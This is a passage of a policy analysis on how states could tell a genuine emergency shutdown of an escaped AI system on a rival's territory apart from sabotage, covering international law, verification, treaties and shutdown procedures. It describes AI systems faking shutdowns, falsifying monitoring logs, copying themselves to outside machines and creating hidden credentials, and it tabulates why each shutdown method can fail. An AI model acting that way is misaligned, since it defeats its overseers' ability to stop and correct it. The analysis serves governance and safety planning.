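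Pleading necessity has consequences that a saboteur would dislike. A is not the only judge of whether it met the conditions. Its obligations to B resume when the danger ends, so it can't keep the cluster offline, and it may have to compensate B. Hungary accepted that it might owe compensation when it pleaded necessity for abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the International Court of Justice recognized necessity as a valid defense in exceptional cases but rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary had other options and had helped bring the situation about.

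Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, covers necessity. It allows a state to act against a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest when doing so is the "sole means of safeguarding it". Schaller points out that the rule gives permission, whereas Article 25 forbids the plea unless a state meets the conditions. The rule also omits the conditions about B's interests and A's own contribution. The manual's commentary restores both, so the substance is much the same, but A could make its case look stronger by quoting only the rule. The manual leaves open whether necessity can cover the use of force.

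The experts are now revising the manual. Under the timetable in Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), they would finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish it in 2027. The ministry describes the revised manual as academic work, not law.

### What A's choice of plea would tell B

A could plead self-defense or countermeasures instead, but both would say something different about B.

| Plea | What A has to show | What it implies about B |
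|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | An armed attack, and a necessary and proportionate response | B attacked A, or an attack came from B's territory |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by B | B broke the law and has to comply |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger that A could not stop in any other way | Nothing, since B may be blameless |

*Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) describes the necessity requirement in self-defense as a limit on what a state may do once it has suffered an armed attack. The plea of necessity is separate and requires no attack, so even a natural disaster can justify it.

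Countermeasures are steps that would normally be illegal, which a state takes to make another state that has broken the law comply with it again. If a private company in B had lost control of its AI system, A would have to show that B's government had failed in its own duty to prevent the harm, and that could take longer than the emergency lasted. Countermeasures also don't excuse harm to other countries, so if a third country relied on B's cluster, A might have to plead necessity toward that country anyway.

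If A pleads necessity, B can help contain the system without admitting wrongdoing, but if A claims self-defense, it treats B as an aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defense, so a state that followed MAIM might naturally choose that plea. A self-defense claim would therefore give B some reason to think that A was responding to B's progress rather than to an escape.

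But a well-advised saboteur might plead necessity because its other legal justifications are weak. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could legally sabotage Chinese AI development. They conclude that this development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so a claim of self-defense would almost certainly fail. In most cases it would not be an unlawful intervention either, so the United States would usually have no grounds for countermeasures. Corn and Jensen also think some carefully designed cyber sabotage would break no rule of international law, so a saboteur could try to stay within those limits and offer no plea.

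A's choice of plea is therefore weak evidence by itself. B would learn more from whether A accepted the consequences of pleading necessity, by paying compensation and letting someone else judge its conduct.

### Doubts about necessity in cyberspace

Lahmann's *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (2023) describes a hypothetical case close to A's. Norwegian operators discover that malicious software is about to burst a gas pipeline. They trace the software to a server near Moscow but can't tell who owns the server. If Norway destroyed the server remotely, it could plead necessity without proving that Russia was responsible.

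Norway officially holds that a state may do this under certain conditions. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland also accept that necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Germany, in a statement quoted in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, says a state may act before it has clearly established the origin of a cyber operation, but expects the state to keep trying to find out who was responsible. The seven states that Lahmann names do not include the United States or China.

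These are statements of principle, and in 2017 Schaller knew of no state that had pleaded necessity in response to a cyber incident. In other fields, courts and tribunals have interpreted the "only way" condition so strictly that the plea almost always fails. Lahmann warns that judges who know how a crisis ended can easily think of something else the state could have done.

Lahmann would give a state the benefit of the doubt if it had prepared an emergency plan and openly followed it, starting with the least intrusive steps. The state would disconnect its own affected systems before acting abroad, and would normally notify the host first unless there were strong signs that this would be futile or counterproductive. B could look for the same pattern. If A had isolated its own networks and asked B to shut the system down before disabling the cluster, A's conduct would at least be consistent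 with fear of an AI escape.

An AI system that had spread widely would be a harder legal case than the pipeline. Lahmann thinks most cyber incidents have a single source, so a state has few possible responses and can reasonably argue that the one it chose was the only way. But economic crises usually require many measures at once, and when a tribunal examines one separately, the government struggles to prove that it was indispensable. If a system had copies in many countries, A would have the same trouble justifying its action against B's cluster.

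Governments have also abused the plea of necessity. Germany relied on it in 1914 to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg. Schaller worries that states could use it as a pretext to interfere with foreign computer networks, and is especially critical of how the Tallinn Manual treats imminence. The Manual counts a danger as imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm is still far off. A could argue that nobody can stop an intelligence recursion once it has begun, and that the last opportunity to act comes months before any system escapes. If B accepted that argument, A could plead necessity for disabling a project that was still fully under control.

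## What could rivals agree on before an emergency?

Suppose A and B agree in advance that either may disable an AI system on the other's territory under certain conditions. After a takedown, B would ask whether those conditions held, and evidence might settle that question. B would have less need to know why A acted. Even if A had been waiting for a real accident to use as a pretext, it would have stayed within rules that B accepted.

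No two rivals have an agreement for telling an emergency AI takedown apart from sabotage. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but most other measures exist only as proposals.

### Criteria that both governments can check

Any agreed conditions would have to be facts that both governments could check, and the usual definitions of loss of control do not meet this standard. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of how American officials could stop a runaway system, uses a RAND definition in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI. The two governments could argue for weeks about what counts as adequate. Colgan and colleagues warn that even within one country, people might not agree quickly enough that a system has crossed the threshold.

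The table gives more concrete criteria. They are illustrations, but the ones about copies and accounts match reasons Colgan and colleagues give for why a shutdown might fail.

| Possible criterion | Who could check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered a shutdown and the system kept running | B, and anyone who can see the cluster's power use | The system could fake a shutdown |
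| Copies of the system are running on machines the operator does not control | The owners of those machines | A saboteur could steal the model and plant copies |
| The system is using accounts that nobody gave it | B and the companies that host the accounts | A human hacker could leave the same traces |
| Services in other countries are failing because of it | The countries affected | The cause may take weeks to establish |

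The failed shutdown may be the most useful criterion, because B can answer a false alarm by showing that it still has control. It could switch the system off for an hour while A watched the cluster's power use. But A could keep demanding tests to slow B down. If each test set B's training back two days and A could demand 20 a year, B would lose 40 days a year. A would probably ask less often if it had to switch off a comparable system of its own each time.

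Suppose that 90 percent of genuine takedowns meet the agreed criteria but only 15 percent of sabotage attacks do, because most saboteurs have no real escape to point to. (These figures are invented, like the others in the examples about A and B.) If B initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the takedown was genuine, learning that it met the criteria raises this to 72 percent, above the 60 percent at which B holds back. If B learns that the takedown didn't meet them, the figure falls to about 5 percent. The criteria would therefore help B recognize sabotage too, but they would make A look guilty if it had responded to a kind of real escape that nobody foresaw.

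They would also fail if they relied only on B's own records. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. Intervention under the 1969 convention on intervention at sea could start from a stranded ship that anyone could see. For an AI system, at least some of the evidence would have to come from machines outside B's cluster.

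### Monitoring and the secrets it exposes

A would be less likely to raise a false alarm if it already knew what B was training and where. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. AI laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed technical office would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

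After a takedown, investigators could check A's story against the same records. If A had attacked a declared run that followed the rules, its claim to have acted for safety would be harder to believe, unless it could show that the system had escaped.

But B has to reveal secrets to give A this assurance. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An inspector who learned how B's largest cluster got its power and who guarded it would know much of what a saboteur needs.

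Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would require on-site inspections, and inspectors might also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two countries also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

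A and B could get stuck in the same way. Suppose A will sign only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of catching an undeclared training run, and B will sign only if its exposure is at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What A can see | Chance of catching an undeclared run | B's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | 40% | 1 |
| Records from the chips | 70% | 4 |
| The inside of the data center | 90% | 8 |

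None of these options satisfies both governments, and better analysis might not help. If A used AI to get more out of the chip records, its chance of catching a run might rise to 85 percent, but it would also learn more about B's methods, so B's exposure might rise to 6. Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can worsen another. Protecting B's secrets leaves A with more doubt, which opponents of the agreement within A can use to demand closer inspection.

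Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI inspectors, which might avoid this because they would report only whether a facility complied. Daley describes chips that could similarly prove cryptographically how their owners had used them, without disclosing the training method. Both governments would still have to trust the technology. B would worry that A had hidden a way to extract more information, and A would worry that B had learned to fool it.

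Both sides also need a reason to join the agreement. Daley thinks mutual warning is plausible when neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they do, the trailing country may welcome monitoring, but the leader has little reason to accept it. MAIM is a response to the fear of such a monopoly, so monitoring may be hardest to agree on when the temptation to sabotage is greatest.

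*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, is much stricter than Daley's example. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, assuming each chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so small hidden clusters would not be much use for a large training run.

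A party could also ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If B were one of them, it could veto an inspection of its own cluster.

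Monitoring training would help less once a system had escaped. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Even with a good view of the cluster where B built the system, A might see little of where it had gone since.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

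A direct line between governments requires much less trust than inspections do. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to the idea at the White House.

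On 25 September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese announcement, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". According to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), one aim of the channel is to help the two countries agree on the main dangers, such as runaway agents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications could matter just as much if A's takedown involved missiles.

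Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still under development. On 17 November, another EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

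Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not discuss how to define it. The United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. If an American official had called that week to report an AI escape in a Chinese cluster, the warning would have come from a government openly trying to hold back China's AI program.

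The channel may not be meant for cases where A thinks it has seen an escape in B and is considering a takedown. Bessent described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. B could use the channel to tell A that one of B's systems had escaped, which would give A less reason to act alone. To cover escapes that A suspects in B, the two governments would need to agree on how much evidence A must send, how quickly B must answer and how long A must wait before acting. They would also need to decide whether A may use B's warnings as grounds for an attack, since B will be slow to send any until this is settled.

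B's government can pass on only what it knows, and its companies may take a while to tell it. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a proposal in the US Congress would set a seven-day limit for reporting incidents to a federal department, which would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Seven days would be much better than the almost twelve weeks that news of the Medicare incident took to reach the Australian government, but an escaped system could still do a lot in a week.

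A saboteur could also send a warning through the channel a few minutes before attacking. B would have more reason to believe A if they had often used the channel for smaller incidents and A's earlier warnings had proved accurate.

### The host shuts the system down first

A could use the channel to ask B to shut the system down, and act itself only if B failed. If B succeeded, there would be no foreign operation whose motive they could dispute.

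This works only if B can stop a system quickly. AI companies have started preparing to do so. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But a powerful system runs on many computers at once, so a company can't stop it by turning off one machine.

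If the company cannot or will not act, the government has to. Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses from most to least precise, and conclude that American officials have no lawful way to cut the power fast enough.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing |
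| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force networks to disconnect the facility | Internet and data center companies | They miss one of the connections |
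| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system in a known location, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments and gives the firm false logs. The original model's developer has no control over the firm's version.

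The most realistic way to force a shutdown would then be a court order. Cutting the power would be a weak last resort, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

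A foreign government could easily misunderstand this delay. Suppose B is the United States, A has asked for a shutdown, and the cluster is still running 12 hours later. American officials might be waiting for a judge, but A's leaders might conclude that the Americans were protecting their AI program. B could reduce this risk on its own by giving its officials a fast, lawful way to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail on how to carry out that decision.

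A and B could also agree on a deadline after which A may act. In the example below, B is more likely to succeed the longer it has, but a system still running is also more likely to have spread beyond the cluster. The chance that it has spread is 10 percent after 6 hours, 25 percent after 12 and 60 percent after 24.

| Deadline | B stops the system itself | B fails, but A can still stop it at the cluster | B fails, and the system has already spread |
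|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 12 hours | 70% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 8% | 12% |

With a 6-hour deadline, there is a 50 percent chance that B misses it and A is free to act on B's territory. With a 24-hour deadline, the chance falls to 20 percent, but in most of those cases A would be too late. It might be easier to choose a deadline before an emergency, when neither government knows whether it will be making or receiving the shutdown request. The country with the most advanced AI would still expect to receive more requests and would probably want a longer deadline.

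### An off-switch with more than one key

When the deadline passed, A could use a joint off-switch to stop B's cluster without hacking or bombing it. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's large clusters. Another option is to build locks into new chips, which would then stop working unless several governments kept approving them. Countries could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it.

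MIRI's researchers suggest these measures to discourage countries from leaving the treaty. B would find a temporary switch easier to accept for an emergency, because a permanent one would disable its hardware for good even if the danger passed within a day.

The more important choice is who can use the switch that shuts down B's AI. If A can use it alone, A can sabotage B's program, but if B also has to agree, B can block a genuine emergency shutdown. A and B could give a third key to a neutral state C and require any two of the three. If B always refuses and C judges both genuine and false claims correctly 80 percent of the time, A could carry out 80 percent of genuine shutdowns and 20 percent of sabotage attempts.

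| Who has to agree | Chance that A can use the switch for sabotage | Chance that B can block a genuine shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 100% |
| Any two of A, B and C | 20% | 20% |

B could also use C's decision as evidence. C would agree to 80 percent of genuine requests and 20 percent of false ones, so its agreement would be four times as likely in a real emergency as in a false one. That would be just enough evidence for B to hold back.

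A suitable C would be hard to find. It would need experts who could judge the evidence within hours, and it could not depend too heavily on A's chips or B's trade. The escaped system or an ordinary hacker might also steal the keys or disable the switch. The switch would not stop copies running on older chips or in another country.

### Enforcement in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would also let a state use force without a joint decision. If there is credible evidence that anyone is building or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, a member may take "Protective Actions" to stop it. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, states should first try milder measures such as sanctions.

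The acting state has to publish a statement of its protective purpose, the activities and equipment it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary or badly targeted, it can respond with measures such as sanctions or a demand that the state give up AI hardware. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

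These terms would require A to state specifically what it was doing, and B could hold A to that statement. If A said it was stopping one project but then kept B's other clusters offline, B could point to what A had said. But the terms let A delay the statement until "security permits", so B could spend the most dangerous hours without one.

A larger problem is that the treaty lets members act against prohibited AI development, which is different from a loss of control. Suppose B trains a forbidden model and keeps it under perfect control. A may attack it whether A fears an accident or falling behind B. But if a permitted system escapes from a monitored facility in B, B has not violated the limits on development, so the clause might not cover A's takedown. The drafters justify the right to act as self-defense, which would also make it harder for A to say that B was blameless.

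The treaty's limits on training might do more to reduce suspicion. If A and B both have to stop at the same level, B can't pull further ahead, so A would gain less by setting B back and B would have less reason to suspect sabotage. This benefit depends on a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

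They also set deadlines for disputes. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based the procedure, allows ten days. They hope these deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

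### From the first alarm to the shutdown

Governments could build a complete procedure from these parts, but very few of the parts exist.

| Part of the procedure | What existed in late 2026 | What was only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Several conflicting definitions of loss of control | A list of facts that rivals accept in advance |
| Monitoring | Satellites and national intelligence agencies | Declared training runs, shared records and inspections |
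| Incident channel | A US–China agreement to set one up | Public rules for staffing, alerts and replies |
| Shutdown by the host | Companies' own procedures, and slow legal routes in the United States | Fast legal powers, and a deadline for foreign action |
| Joint off-switch | Nothing in use | Mutual switches and chips that need several governments' approval |
| Enforcement | No agreement that covers AI | The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty |

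Suppose A and B have nevertheless agreed on all of it, with a 12-hour deadline and a temporary switch that needs two of three keys.

| Hour | What should happen | How a saboteur in A could abuse it | How B could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finds copies of B's newest model on machines in a third country | Plant the copies | Hide earlier signs of an escape |
| 1 | A alerts B and identifies the machines | Send an alert too vague to check | Leave the alert unanswered |
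| 3 | B orders a shutdown while A and C watch the cluster's power use | Demand a shutdown without meeting the criteria | Switch off only part of the cluster |
| 6 | C compares records from A, B and the third country | Ask for records that reveal B's methods | Withhold records as trade secrets |
| 12 | The deadline passes with the system still running | Refuse more time although B has nearly finished | Keep asking for more time |
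| 13 | A and C use their keys, and the cluster stops | Put pressure on C to agree | Move the system to chips without a switch |

B could end the crisis with the test at hour 3 if the cluster shuts down and the copies elsewhere stop too. If the cluster stays on, B's own engineers will have seen the shutdown fail, and B will find it much harder to argue later that A invented the escape.

The cluster might also go offline while the outside copies keep running. Disabling B's hardware would then achieve little, because the system no longer depends on it. If A still insisted on disabling the cluster, B would have a strong reason to suspect sabotage. If A's concern were safety, it would ask the third country for help with the machines there.

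At hour 6, B might have an honest reason to withhold records, but A could not tell whether B was stalling. C could examine the records privately and tell A only whether they supported the alarm. If C had good relations with B, A might doubt C's answer.

At hour 12, B could cut the cluster's outside connections and let C confirm it, in exchange for another six hours from A. This would reduce the danger while B kept working. If A wanted to sabotage B's program, it would dislike the offer because B might save its system. If B were only stalling, it would dislike having to take the cluster offline. But if the system had already learned to use connections that B didn't know about, A would have given the system six more hours.

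This timetable is much faster than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Under the treaty, if A's alert at hour 1 counted as a formal complaint, B would still have a full day left to acknowledge it when A and C used their keys. But 13 hours may still be too long. If the system was spreading by the minute, A might act at hour 2 without waiting for B or C, and would then have to persuade B that it had no time to follow the procedure.

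A could also abuse the procedure after the shutdown. If B needs A's consent to switch the cluster back on, A could keep finding reasons to withhold it. Even if A had good reasons to disable the cluster, it could still be holding back B's AI program six months later. A and B could prevent this by setting a restart date in advance and allowing only C to postpone it.

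## Would renouncing sabotage remove the problem?

Even under an agreed procedure, A could disable B's cluster if certain conditions held. Under two RAND proposals from 2026, countries would instead protect their own AI programs rather than threaten their rivals'.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Washington could make the promise official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate other countries. Mazarr thinks the two governments trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, but he thinks they could build on it, for example by working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

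The other three elements are better intelligence, continued investment and resilience. Intelligence agencies would track foreign AI programs, trace attacks and watch for signs of a loss of control. Investment would keep the United States from falling so far behind that it acted out of desperation. Mazarr considers resilience the most important, and it includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending AI infrastructure, and preparing the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

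Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. He wants countries to keep enough ways of retaliating that nobody expects to get away with an attack on their AI.

Two parts of the plan conflict if both countries adopt it. Each would hide its own data centers while trying to learn as much as possible about the other's. The better B hid its work, the less A would know about how fast B was progressing.

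### AGI Rideout

The AGI Rideout strategy does not depend on a promise from China. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep American leaders' options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

An unsigned review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says the plan includes hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel, and would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer sees a contradiction, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a government can tell when its rival is close to AGI but expect the new center to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. Dangerous uses may be easier to notice, though, because a state has to build and test a new weapon, while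 a laboratory might reach AGI without doing anything visible from outside.

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes some drawbacks of this kind of protection. A country must spend most of the money and accept most of the slowdown in AI progress in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most of the American AI ecosystem and may resist measures that make them less efficient. The review casts doubt on Frelinger and Mueller's description of their strategy as relatively cheap.

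### How fast would a lead grow?

Both proposals work best if a country that falls behind has time to catch up. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks it would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. He argues that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. He adds that scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories will still have to make products.

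Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion would leave rivals far behind. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on what would happen if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment.

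Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites researchers' own estimates that AI has made them about two to four times as productive, though the reports behind these figures urge great caution. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly meant coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In February, he had used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

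Making researchers more productive speeds up the whole project by a smaller amount. Suppose half of B's research time goes to work that AI makes four times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The project then takes 62.5 percent as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/4), so B moves 1.6 times as fast.

If B starts three months ahead and A has no such help, B's lead grows to about ten months after a year. If A has the same tools, the lead doesn't grow. But if a recursion made B's whole project ten times faster and A's no faster, the lead would grow to more than nine years over the same year. (The numbers in this and the other examples about A and B are invented.) A runaway lead therefore requires a large speed-up that A can't quickly copy.

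The 2026 evidence supports the first part of that condition more than the second. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay responding to calls to pace AI development, similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up AI capabilities. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling early leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves. Mazarr's case for patience looks weaker if he means that progress will be slow, but it could still hold if rivals speed up together.

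### What a pledge would change

A promise not to sabotage AI projects would make a takedown easier to interpret, because B would no longer expect attacks as a routine part of the competition. Suppose that without a pledge, B expects seven saboteurs to invent an emergency for every three genuine takedowns. B therefore gives A's claim of an emergency a 30 percent chance of being true, below the 60 percent it needs to hold back. If the pledge deters six of the seven saboteurs, the chance rises to 75 percent and B holds back.

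An emergency exception to the pledge could undo some of this. Under MAIM, some attackers would openly say they were enforcing a red line. With a pledge in force, an emergency would be their only acceptable excuse. If two of them claimed an emergency instead, B would expect three false claims for every three true ones. The chance that a claim was true would fall to 50 percent, and B would retaliate even though the pledge had reduced sabotage overall.

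The alternative is a pledge with no exceptions. In an earlier example, A would act if it was at least 20 percent sure of an escape when it cared only about the escape, and at least 5 percent sure when it also wanted to weaken B. Suppose the sanctions and lost trust from breaking the pledge add 30 to the operation's cost of 20. The thresholds rise to 50 and 35 percent, and A would carry out plain sabotage only if weakening B was worth more than 50. But if A cared only about safety and was 40 percent sure of an escape, it would now leave the system running.

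Ideally, the penalty would apply only to saboteurs, but governments would then have to decide whether the emergency was real and whether A had acted because of it. An exception with agreed criteria would help with the first question, but A could still use a genuine escape as a pretext for sabotage.

Mazarr proposes that each side promise not to pre-empt the other's AI "progress", but the two sides could disagree about what that word covers. A could say that an escaped system was no longer part of B's progress, and B would probably reply that the cluster still was part of it. The pledge would also need to cover wartime because, as Mueller points out, either country might attack the other's AI sector during a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI.

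A genuine emergency takedown could also trigger retaliation. Mazarr's plan deters attacks by making retaliation nearly certain, so B would be prepared to respond forcefully when its cluster went down. B could reduce this risk by making clear in advance that it would investigate before retaliating, although saboteurs might exploit the delay.

Signs that the two governments were still considering sabotage would make even a carefully written pledge harder to believe. CNAS's proposed exercise on intervening to stop Chinese AGI is not official policy, but Chinese officials would have reason to ask whether the Pentagon was doing similar planning. Mueller says that positive incentives tend to work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. The United States and China could, for example, make some technology exchange conditional on keeping the pledge.

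### How hardening interferes with an emergency shutdown

The measures that protect B's program from a disarming strike can also protect an escaped AI system.

| Protective measure | How it helps against a strike | How it could hinder an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A does not know where to aim | A cannot tell where the system is running or whether it has stopped |
| Dispersal | Losing one site does little damage | Responders have to stop the system at every site |
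| Backup power and networks | The cluster keeps working after an attack | Cutting the main supply is not enough |
| Fast recovery | B can soon resume work | A hidden copy may return along with the service |
| Active defenses | B can block missiles or intruders | B's defenses also block A's safety measure |

Dispersal may hinder an emergency responder more than a saboteur. Suppose B divides its cluster among ten sites, and A has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. A saboteur still disables 95 percent of the capacity on average, as it would at a single site. But if the escaped system has a copy at every site, an emergency responder has to succeed at all ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is about 60 percent (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

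Hardening makes the difference larger. If the chance of success at each site falls to 50 percent, a saboteur can still expect to disable half the program, but an emergency responder has about a 0.1 percent chance of stopping every copy.

However, a resilient B can be more patient. In the retaliation example, B loses 60 if it leaves sabotage unanswered and 40 if it retaliates against a genuine takedown. If better protection and faster recovery reduce the 60 to 25, B can hold back when it is only 38 percent sure that the emergency was real. If it starts out 30 percent sure, it needs evidence about 1.5 times as likely in an emergency as in sabotage, instead of 3.5 times.

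Resilience also reduces what A can gain. If B can rebuild quickly, setting it back might be worth 5 to A instead of 15. With no penalty for breaking a pledge, an A with mixed motives would then need to be 15 percent sure of an escape before acting, up from 5 percent, so it would attack on weak evidence less often.

It is less certain whether hardening would calm A. Hendrycks and Khoja think an opaque and heavily hardened race would cause panic, and the *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that China might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI from attack would give a country little extra offensive power, so they should be less threatening than most weapons. He also thinks the two approaches conflict, because a country can't maximize its protection while remaining vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

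A can avoid some of this conflict by making its society more resilient. For Mazarr, this includes protecting critical infrastructure, greatly strengthening cybersecurity and planning how to operate with damaged systems. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. If A's hospitals and power grid could withstand an escaped system, A would have less reason to disable B's cluster, although this resilience would not protect the escaped system itself. Halving the harm from an escape would raise A's threshold for acting on safety grounds from 20 to 40 percent, and A would have more time to check the evidence.

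### A shutdown controlled by the host

If B can reliably shut down its own AI systems, A has less need to get past B's defenses. B could protect its sites from foreign attack while giving its own staff a way to disconnect the computers from all power and networks. The controls would have to work without the AI system's cooperation and be inaccessible to it.

This resolves much of the conflict if B notices the escape, wants to stop it and still controls the hardware involved. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan in place before a crisis, according to Smith and colleagues. B's plan would have to cover who may order a shutdown, how staff at different sites would coordinate, and when they could restore service.

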